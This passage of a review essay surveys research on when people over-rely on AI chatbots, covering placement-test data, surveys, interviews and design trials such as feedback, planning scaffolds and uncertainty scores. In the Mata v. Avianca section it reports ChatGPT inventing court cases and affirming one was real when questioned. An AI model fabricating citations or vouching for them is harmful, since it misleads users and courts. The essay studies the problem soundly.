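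The researchers measured what students still knew using questions that the placement test adds at random, about one in every 30, because the test otherwise adapts to each student's answers. Under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. That would lower a student's chance of a right answer from 60% to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance from 60% to about 74%.

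We would expect these opposite results if students used AI in unsupervised tests and had learned less beforehand. But the evidence for lost knowledge is much weaker than the evidence for faster work. It rests on 6,698 supervised answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random to see how often chance would produce so large a difference. The result was borderline (p = 0.056), but clearer when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty (p = 0.027).

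Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI. The homework records and placement tests come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried through word problems got them wrong on later tests. The researchers could think of no single cause other than AI use that would explain all their results, but two causes together might. AI could have made unsupervised work faster while weaker reading, for example after the pandemic school closures, made word problems harder under supervision. The test records begin only in the second half of 2020, which leaves only a short period before ChatGPT for comparison.

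Students may also have learned less because using AI on the placement test reduced the practice they were given. Many take the test once at home, practise the topics they did badly on, and then take it again. If they use AI the first time, ALEKS may credit them with knowledge they don't have and give them less practice in it. AI would still be responsible for the harm, but through misleading test scores as well as delegated practice.

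Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which has a commercial interest in how schools respond to AI. The Turkish experiment that gave AI to some classrooms at random remains better evidence of cause and effect. But in the ALEKS records, students left to themselves seem to hand over practice to AI on a large scale, and they do so most where it is easiest.

### Invented cases in court

Court cases give a closer view of single failures, because lawyers have to explain themselves to a judge. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit in New York by a man who said a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline argued in 2023 that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for earlier cases that supported his side, and it invented several. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing.

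Judge Kevin Castel's order of June 2023 describes several missed chances to catch the error. LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar but did not look up the cases. When Schwartz doubted one of them, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. The airline's lawyers then said they could not find some of the cases. When the court ordered copies, LoDuca and Schwartz filed text that ChatGPT had produced. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, and he objected particularly to their standing by the cases after the court had questioned whether they were real.

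Schwartz could not find one of the cases elsewhere, but he supposed it was unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. He had effectively put the chance of an invented case at zero, so by the rule for when to check, even a one-minute check was not worthwhile. LoDuca instead trusted a colleague he had known for many years, but both lawyers could assume that someone or something else had done the checking.

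Asking ChatGPT for leads may not have been a mistake, and Castel wrote that lawyers may properly use reliable AI tools. The lawyers' mistake was accepting the answers without checking them. Looking up a handful of cases in a legal database would have taken minutes, and skipping that step risked the client's case and the lawyers' reputations. Lawyers who file invented cases now have less excuse, because publicity about this case makes it more likely that they knew of the risk and still didn't check.

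Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, such as false citations. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Researchers cannot calculate a rate of overreliance from that number because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The database also leaves out lawyers who found and removed false citations and those whose false citations nobody noticed. A rising count could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started looking up every case.

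## Surveys and interviews

In surveys and interviews, researchers can ask people why they accepted a chatbot's wrong answer, which usage records rarely show. Most of these people never have to explain themselves, unlike Steven Schwartz, who had to tell a judge why he had not checked his cases. Researchers can also reach people who decided not to use a chatbot and so left no record.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

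*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked each person for three real examples of this use and kept 936 in total. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

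People reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. This often meant checking the AI's answer against their request or another source. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves.

With each extra point of confidence in the AI, the odds that someone reported critical thinking were about half as high. A 60% chance at one level of confidence would be about 43% at the next. With each extra point of self-confidence, the odds were about 30% higher, so the same 60% chance would be 66%. The evidence for self-confidence was weaker (p = 0.026, compared with p < 0.001 for confidence in the AI).

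Thinking less critically is not necessarily a mistake if the AI is usually right. Lee and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the AI's answers, so their results can't be used to tell reasonable trust from overreliance. In every example the person had already chosen to use AI, so the survey is more informative about how people accept answers than about how they decide to ask for them.

The survey also cannot show that confidence caused people to think less. An easy task, such as making an email more polite, takes little thought, and most people would trust a chatbot with it. The researchers accounted for the broad type of task but not its difficulty, so easy tasks could explain part of the relationship.

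People also described in their own words why they had not thought critically, or what had made it hard to do so. Most of their answers match a part of the rule for when checking is worthwhile.

| Reason or obstacle | People who mentioned it | What it means for checking |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted the AI to do the task | 83 | An error seems unlikely |
| They could not get the AI to improve its answer | 72 | Finding an error may not help |
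| They found it hard to inspect the answer, for example because they did not know the subject | 58 | A check would catch few errors |
| The task was trivial | 55 | An error would cost little |
| They had no time | 44 | Checking costs too much |
| The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 | An error would cost little |
| Checking was not part of their job | 11 | Someone else may catch the error |

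Some of these reasons are sound. A marketer left the checking to colleagues whose job it was, and a sales representative who could be fired for missing a daily quota had little time to think about each answer. Others sound more like habit. One person who had ChatGPT make a passage more professional was so sure it could do this that they "just never thought about it".

The most common reason for thinking critically, which 116 people mentioned, was to avoid a bad outcome. A pharmacist, for example, double-checked a document because mistakes in it could lead to suspension. Microsoft Research concludes that people naturally evaluate answers more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. But they have to recognise the risk first. Schwartz's client had a lot to lose, but Schwartz did not check because he did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases.

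Participants usually said that AI reduced the effort of thinking, but they said this less often about evaluation. They reported that recalling and finding facts took less effort in 72% of examples and more in 4%. For evaluation, they reported less effort in 55% of examples and more in 16%. Lee and colleagues warn that some participants confused the whole task being easier with critical thinking being easier.

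Press accounts of the survey by Lee and colleagues went further than its evidence. Al-Sibai (2025), in *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, wrote that trusting AI seemed to be wearing away people's critical thinking. Berger (2025), in *AI might already be warping our brains*, presented "atrophied and unprepared" as the study's warning, but the phrase comes from the paper's introduction, which summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. Lee and colleagues surveyed each person once and did not test anyone's skills, so they could not have found that people were losing them. They also state that their analysis does not establish causation. Bainbridge may still be right, but the experiments that tested people after taking AI away are much better evidence.

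### Asking people how difficulty affects their use

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked students and staff at a German university campus whether they used AI for simple, difficult and complex problems. The researchers ran the survey three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 people, some of whom left or joined between waves. They had no control group and ran no significance tests.

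| | Said they used AI for difficult problems | For simple problems | For complex problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 52.4% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| Wave 2 | 52.8% | 58.0% | 44.4% |
| Wave 3 | 73.9% | 56.5% | 47.8% |

Hümmer and colleagues think people learned to use AI where it helps most, on problems that are demanding but well defined. That is possible, but there is very little evidence for it. In the first wave, two more people said they used AI for simple problems than for difficult ones. In the third wave, 17 people said they used it for difficult problems and 13 for simple ones.

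Participants also received four mathematics problems and said whether they had asked ChatGPT about each one. These are the results from the third wave.

| Problem | Asked ChatGPT | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Find 20% of 150 | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| Identify a right angle in a triangle | 43.5% | 81.0% |
| Find a probability involving two draws | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Maximise profit within given limits | 63.6% | 47.8% |

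The paper also gives 13.0% as the accuracy on the last problem, but its count of 11 right answers from 23 people supports 47.8%.

When given specific problems, people asked ChatGPT more often as the problems got harder, as in the Stanford experiments. ChatGPT may not have caused the fall in accuracy, because people make more mistakes on harder problems anyway. Hümmer and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of people who asked ChatGPT and people who didn't. In the first wave, only 41% asked it about the last problem, and accuracy was about the same, at 50%.

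The researchers also report that people were badly overconfident. In the third wave, 93.8% thought their solution to the last problem was correct, 46 percentage points more than the share who were right. But the first figure is 15 of 16 people, while the second is 11 of 23. If all 11 correct answers came from those 16 people, the gap would be only 25 points, though at least four people would still have wrongly believed they had solved the problem.

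The share of participants who said they could check answers to difficult problems fell from 86% in the first wave to 68% in the third. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that people's skills were eroding. The changing mix of participants could also explain the drop, since students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. If people had overestimated their ability to check answers, some loss of confidence would make their beliefs more accurate.

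### Motives and frequency

More than half of the people in the third wave said they used AI for simple problems, but only one in 22 asked ChatGPT for 20% of 150. These can both be true, since someone may use AI for some simple problems, such as rewording a sentence, and work out percentages themselves. But the general question gives little idea of how often people delegate simple tasks. In the Stanford experiments, by contrast, people used the chatbot more on simple tasks than a separate sample had said they would.

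People are better placed to report their motives, because nobody else can observe a worry about suspension or a wish to save energy. But someone asked to explain a choice may give a reason they did not have at the time. This is a particular problem for reflexive delegation, where people use a chatbot without weighing the choice. They have no reasoning to remember, but may still give a researcher a sensible explanation.

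People may also describe how they think they should work rather than how they do. When Hümmer and colleagues asked the 23 people in their third wave how they approached difficult or complex problems, nine chose a sequence of thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT. Only four chose one that began with ChatGPT. Usage records would better show whether people think first, but they would need to include what happened before the first prompt.

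### Reassurance and tasks worth keeping

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, interviewed seven heavy users of chatbots, chosen from 78 people who had answered a screening survey. All seven had used a chatbot for at least 13 of 22 everyday tasks and decisions, such as choosing a recipe or handling a conflict.

The seven participants often asked a chatbot about choices they had nearly made already. One student who wanted to wear jeans to a conference asked ChatGPT whether that would be acceptable. Six used a chatbot to check what they planned to say in places such as classes and meetings. Two asked about impulse purchases. One wanted to hear that the purchase was irrational, and then did not buy the item. The other wanted permission, and asked ChatGPT instead of his friends because he expected it to tell him what he wanted to hear.

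In the cost-benefit formula, the benefit of asking is a right answer, but these people were partly looking for confidence. A chatbot can make someone more confident without changing their decision, so an experiment that measures only changed answers would miss that benefit, as well as the harm of becoming more confident in a bad choice. The man who wanted permission to buy something had chosen his adviser carefully, so he was not delegating reflexively, but he may still have relied on the chatbot too much.

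The interviewees also handed over whole tasks they did not consider worth their effort, and then followed the chatbot's suggestions without looking further. They chose different tasks to hand over. A doctoral student ranked his tasks and delegated administrative work and course assignments to save energy for research, accepting that the results might be worse. An undergraduate let a chatbot plan his trips but chose his own laptop because he was interested in electronics.

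People who rank tasks in advance are delegating deliberately, but they can miss exceptions. If the doctoral student delegates all his course assignments, he may hand over one that would have taught him something he needs for his research.

Two interviewees worried that their creativity or problem-solving would decline, but the group planned to use chatbots as much as before or more. The doctoral student expected chatbots to get better at solving problems much faster than he would, so he thought he would do better to learn how to use them. In effect, he placed a low value on practice (S in the formula) because he expected always to have the AI. These interviews can't establish how common such reasoning is, because they covered only seven people, all selected for heavy use.

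### Why professionals do or do not ask

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at the decision to ask an AI. It drew on 16 interviews in the United States about journalism, law, medicine and the public sector. Five of the interviewees were mainly researchers who had worked closely with professionals, so some of the evidence is second-hand. The interviews suggested four influences on the decision: the professional's background, their view of the AI, the consequences for them, and the consequences for others, such as patients and employers.

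Professionals with more expertise often saw less reason to ask AI. Journalists, who may have to cover unfamiliar subjects, welcomed AI that could search and organise documents. Lawyers also used such tools, but one interviewee pointed out that a junior lawyer who reads every document comes to know the whole case. Interviewees said doctors seldom used AI to review patients' histories, partly because they trusted their own judgement more.

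People were also more willing to ask a chatbot when they could easily spot a mistake. A public health worker was comfortable asking for spreadsheet formulas because a bad one would not work when typed in. But a formula can also run without an error and calculate the wrong thing.

Interviewees gave liability as a reason not to ask a chatbot, especially in law and medicine. Some AI companies offer to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer remains responsible to the client. An interviewee in medicine said that a doctor who is liable for a patient would not want instructions from an algorithm unless its makers took over the liability. Interviewees were more comfortable with AI for administrative work, where mistakes do less harm.

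A doctor who avoids AI for this reason may be acting sensibly, even if the patient would have been better off with its help. Whether this is underreliance depends on whether it is judged by the doctor's interests or the patient's. The experiments on when people ask for AI help and accept it mostly left out this conflict, because their participants faced no lawsuits and were usually deciding only for themselves.

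Other reasons had little to do with accuracy or time. One interviewee believed in writing everything personally. Another said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Shame may discourage people from using AI and from admitting that they have, which is another reason to doubt surveys of how often people use it.

### Dependent and autonomous offloading

People who use a chatbot equally often may differ greatly in how much of the thinking they leave to it. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dependent offloading, in which the AI replaces a person's own thinking, from autonomous offloading, in which the person uses the AI's output to develop their own ideas. For example, a student who submits the chatbot's essay plan offloads dependently, while one who compares it with their own plan offloads autonomously.

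The researchers measured dependent and autonomous offloading with four statements each, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement about dependent offloading was "I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly", and one about autonomous offloading was "I use AI suggestions as a starting point for my own thinking".

The final sample of 589 people, mostly Chinese university students, completed three surveys two weeks apart. The first covered how they used AI. The second covered immediate benefits, interest in their work, and how far they let AI decide what was important. The third covered their abilities.

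| What people later reported | Correlation with dependent offloading | Correlation with autonomous offloading |
|---|---|---|
| Getting tasks done faster and more easily | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Letting AI direct their thinking | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Interest in thinking problems through | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Ability to do similar tasks without AI | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| Creativity | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| Careful, deep thinking | −0.16 | 0.28 |
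| Independent judgement | −0.30 | 0.14 |

Both kinds of offloading were associated with the same immediate benefit, but one was associated with higher later self-ratings of ability and the other with lower ones. If those ratings are accurate, people cannot reliably judge whether they are using AI well by whether they feel it has saved them time. The Turkish students who learned less with an unrestricted chatbot without noticing are stronger evidence of the same problem.

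The relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.23 means that dependent offloading accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people rated their ability to work without AI. Zhu and colleagues did not measure that ability at the start of the study, so people who already doubted themselves may have let AI do more. They also did not test anyone, so the results concern people's opinions of their abilities.

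Among people who said they monitored their own understanding while using AI, dependent offloading was less strongly linked to letting AI direct their thinking, but its link to lower interest in the work was no weaker.

The two kinds of offloading were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, so people who did more of one did not tend to do less of the other. The same person may let a chatbot write a routine email and argue with it about an essay. Dependent offloading can be deliberate rather than reflexive. The doctoral student in Kim and colleagues' study let AI do his coursework after deciding it was not worth his energy. Dependent offloading is also not always overreliance, since someone adding up sixty receipts has little to gain from using the chatbot's total as a starting point for their own thinking.

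### How many people accept answers without checking

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Of these adults, 49% said they used chatbots, and about a quarter said they used them daily. The survey's margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

The best recent figure on unchecked answers comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. According to the announcement in The New Times, 66% "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy" and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI.

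The 66% who accept unchecked answers are probably a share of people who use AI, perhaps at work, rather than of everyone surveyed. According to the same announcement, 66% of people use AI regularly, so if the first figure covered everyone, almost all regular users would have to be accepting unchecked answers. The figure also counts people rather than answers, so someone who once copied a chatbot's suggestion for a party game may count the same as someone who never checks a contract.

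A newer survey looks more alarming but is less reliable. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,127 American adults in April 2026. Only 17.4% of AI users said they "always verify the information AI provides". But just 2.4% of the sample had never used an AI tool to find information, whereas 51% of adults in the Pew survey did not use chatbots. Although AI tools include more than chatbots, the gap is large enough to suggest that the sample contained far too many AI users.

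Even in a representative sample, "always" would be the wrong standard. Someone who follows the rule for checking by verifying medical advice but not film recommendations would be left out of the 17.4%. It would be more useful to ask people about the last AI answer they acted on, whether they checked it, and what the consequences of a mistake would have been.

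## Tests of ways to improve the decision

Surveys can show why people don't check a chatbot's answer. To find out what would get them to check, researchers change what the chatbot shows or asks, then compare people who get the new version with people who don't. Many of these changes address one term of the cost-benefit formula. A message about lost practice draws attention to S, a confidence score gives an estimate of p(AI), and a quotation from a source makes an answer easier to check. Others add a step that makes people stop and think.

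### Feedback on how people use the AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to get learners to ask for fewer complete answers without limiting what the AI would give them. They note that stricter AI tutors can discourage weaker learners, and that students may get around the restrictions. In their trial, 704 adults in the UK did ten practice fraction problems with an AI assistant, then six test problems without it. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only to people who asked for it.

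After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message that a language model wrote from their chat record. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. A chart showed where the problem fell on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell people how much help to ask for. Another group instead earned points, which had no cash value, based on how much help they had requested. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

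| | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | – | 65% |
| **AI only** | 18% | 62% |
| **AI with feedback** | 13% | 67% |
| **AI with points** | 15% | 58% |
| **AI with feedback and points** | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, people who got feedback asked for the answer on about 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% for those who didn't. Their test scores were also about 5.5 percentage points higher, or one more problem solved for every three people. Both results are borderline, because the p-values (0.026 and 0.030) come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06.

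The remedies also had little harm to undo, because people who had the AI without a remedy did not do reliably worse on the test than people who never had it. Feedback raised scores only to about the level of the group without AI. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the full answer put many people off. Only 39% of the AI-only group asked for it, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Withholding the full answer until someone asks for it may itself be a useful remedy, but this trial did not test that, because every version of the assistant did it.

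After asking for one answer, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. Feedback did not stop people from asking for a first answer, but it seems to have interrupted a habit of asking. People with feedback don't seem to have formed a better estimate of p(self), since they got no better at predicting their test scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They may have given more thought to practice. They may also have felt watched, since being told after every problem that the assistant did most of the work could feel like a reproach.

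Users who got the feedback rated the practice as no more tiring than users with the AI alone did. The points worked less well than the feedback. They made people use the assistant less overall, but did not reliably reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores.

### Planning before prompting

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested an intervention that came before the AI had produced anything. In the study, 297 American adults wrote two workplace briefs with OpenAI's GPT-5.3, one on whether a city should move its staff to a four-day week. For the first brief, about half the participants had a "scaffold", a set of panels that appeared after their first request. The panels showed questions about who would read the brief and what it should achieve, then offered ways to split the job into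 parts. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

An AI model graded the briefs from 1 to 4 with the formatting removed. People who had the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher than those who didn't on the first brief, and 0.07 points higher on the second, which they wrote without it. Human raters who graded 107 of the briefs found differences of more than 0.4 points on both, but they saw the formatting. On the second brief, the prompts of people who had used the scaffold averaged 14.4 out of 39 for clear goals and sensible steps, compared with 11.1 for the others.

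The first brief took 28 minutes with the scaffold and 16 without. People using the scaffold also found the work more demanding (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0), felt less in control, and rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale.

Nearly 12 extra minutes is a lot of time for a slightly better brief, but people might need to spend it only once. Both groups spent about 11 minutes on the second brief, and those who had used the scaffold kept most of their advantage. If the advantage lasted for ten more briefs, the extra time would average about a minute per brief. However, the researchers tested only the next brief, in the same session. Three days later, 65% of the scaffold group could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. But only about half of the participants answered, and naming a topic is an easy test of memory.

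For the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in much of the task's wording as a prompt, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. The share was 37% among people who had used the scaffold and 44% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Kewenig and colleagues call this the most complete form of overreliance. That seems too strong, since the task description was clear and pasting it in was a quick way to start. The trial also didn't test whether planning changes the decision to ask an AI, because everyone was writing with one.

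### Cognitive forcing

Paying Shaw and Nave's participants and showing them their results made them override more of the AI's wrong answers. A less human-like presentation may have helped Dreyfuss and Raux's participants choose when to use an AI. Most other trials change what people see or do just before they decide.

Cognitive forcing means adding an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The steps most helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

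Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show users before or alongside their work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing*, 214 people reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, such as an analysis of product reviews. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, for example by leaving out an essential step. One group just clicked "Proceed" before giving their verdict. A second had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. A third had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth did both exercises.

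According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the evidence for this is weak. People who answered it missed fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008), but not reliably fewer than people who just clicked "Proceed". The results for overall accuracy contradict each other. The assumptions group judged the plans and drafts most accurately in the raw figures, but least accurately in a model that adjusts for the task and for people's thinking styles, where its odds of a correct judgement were less than half those of the "Proceed" group. Until someone explains the contradiction, this trial is not good evidence that either question works.

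The question about assumptions may also have made some people more sympathetic to the plan. One person in a separate set of 12 interviews said the question "gave insight into how the AI thinks". But people can understand why a plan takes a certain step without noticing that another step is missing. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the suggested assumptions, so its output influenced what people questioned.

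### Explanations and sources

Explanations give people something to check, but they can also make people follow an AI more without improving the decisions they make with it, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations that reviews earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations do help when they make the AI's answers easier to check.

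An explanation can make checking worthwhile by making it quicker. For the woman whose two sets of accounts disagree, a three-minute check was not worthwhile. If the chatbot points to the two entries that don't match, she can look them up in one minute, which is worthwhile. A page of fluent reasoning about how accounts can disagree would only give her more to read.

Many explanations seem to make little difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people. Some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, others saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and others saw no explanation. Average confidence in their decisions was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups, and the groups reported relying on the AI to about the same degree.

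Adding sources to a chatbot's answers can help people judge when to rely on it, but can also reassure people who never check them. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) studied explanations, sources and inconsistencies in chatbot answers. According to Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) in *When Should I Trust This?*, sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the chatbot more credible. People who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the chatbot, though some overreliance remained. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also notes that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim only weakly.

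Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who valued sources but admitted they might not check them when in a hurry. They preferred to see the relevant passage beside the claim instead of following a link. This would make checking easier, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' result suggests it should. However, a quotation helps only if the chatbot has copied it correctly and kept it in context.

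### Stating uncertainty

If a chatbot marked its doubtful answers, people could check those and accept the rest. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether this makes people more selective. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers had chosen the advice so that half of it was wrong.

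Some participants saw the AI's least certain words highlighted in red. Others saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information, and others saw reasoning that led towards an answer without stating it. On the logic questions, the highlighting and the reasoning both helped people resist wrong advice, but people also tended to follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer reliably made people more selective on those questions, and no remedy did so on the bean task. None of the remedies reliably raised the number of right answers.

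People got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62%.

A weakness of highlighting is that it shows which words were hard for the model to predict, not which claims are likely to be false. The word "large" may be highlighted only because "big" was about as likely, while an invented name may go unhighlighted because the model gave it a high probability.

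In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared more and less detailed uncertainty scores. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a smaller version of GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web.

| Uncertainty score | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Final answers that were right |
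|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| **One for the whole answer** | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| **One for each step of the reasoning** | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| **One for each word** | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the scores made people reliably more selective or more accurate. Scores for each word made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step led people to open fewer links and make fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants used the scores, which were meant to encourage checking, to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere.

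The scores may have failed because the model was often confident when it was wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who saw only its decisions. Those who saw its confidence followed its wrong advice more when the AI was overconfident, and less when its confidence was suitably low. Similarly, in *Beyond Accuracy*, people did much better with an AI whose confidence tracked whether it was right. The usefulness of stated uncertainty therefore depends on the AI's calibration, which designers can't fix by displaying the number differently.

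People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought 85% confidence was the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 Americans one example of a chatbot's answer, with or without a confidence label or sources. The labels and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct, but this is a minor weakness because people no longer need a warning by then. A bigger limitation is that participants only rated the answer and did not have to act on it.

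### Objections to friction

Designers call steps that slow people down "friction". The evidence largely supports the objection that users dislike it. Kewenig and colleagues' participants rated the AI as less helpful even though they wrote better briefs, and one of Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". But dislike isn't universal. After trying three versions, seven of the 12 interviewees named the one with no added question as the least useful.

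Kewenig and colleagues reply that how easy a tool feels is a poor guide to how much it helps. They suggest spreading the planning questions over the whole task and showing people how their answers improved the result. This is reasonable, but annoyance still burdens the user and belongs in c(AI) along with time and effort. The researchers concede that people will probably decline an optional tool that feels unhelpful.

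Another objection is that friction mainly helps people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who already like thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found this for cognitive forcing, and they call for research on adjusting its amount and timing to the person. Maier and colleagues found no sign that their feedback worked better for these people. That is encouraging, but the trial's main effect was borderline, so it could easily have missed a difference between groups. People with a low need for cognition had more to gain, since they asked for full answers more often and did worse on the test.

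The most serious objection is that friction can make people go from relying on the AI too much to relying on it too little. Bo and colleagues found signs of this when they tested highlighting, and Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting doubtful passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Bo and colleagues reply that designers may have to decide which mistake matters more for each task.

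How often the AI is wrong also matters. Suppose a warning makes people reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right half the time** | 100 | 25 |
| **AI right 95% of the time** | 10 | About 48 |

With the better AI, the warning does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a legal filing but is unlikely for a film recommendation. Bo and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues both gave participants wrong advice about half the time, so friction had a better chance to help in their trials than it would with a more accurate chatbot.

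### One session or repeated use

Every trial of feedback, planning, forcing steps or stated uncertainty whose length is clear took place in a single session, though Kewenig and colleagues added a memory survey three days later. None of them followed people through weeks of their own work. The longer studies, of Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor and the chess programme, instead controlled what help learners could get.

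With repeated use, people might learn to plan their requests without a scaffold, or they might learn to click through it. Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer, the most successful of their remedies, could suffer from "alarm fatigue", in which people stop noticing warnings that are usually unnecessary. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, refusals fell within a single session, which suggests this can happen quickly.

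Bo and colleagues suggest showing warnings only when errors are especially likely. People would see fewer warnings and have more reason to take each one seriously. But the chatbot or its operator would need to identify when errors are likely, and the trials of stated uncertainty show that a model's own estimate can be unreliable.
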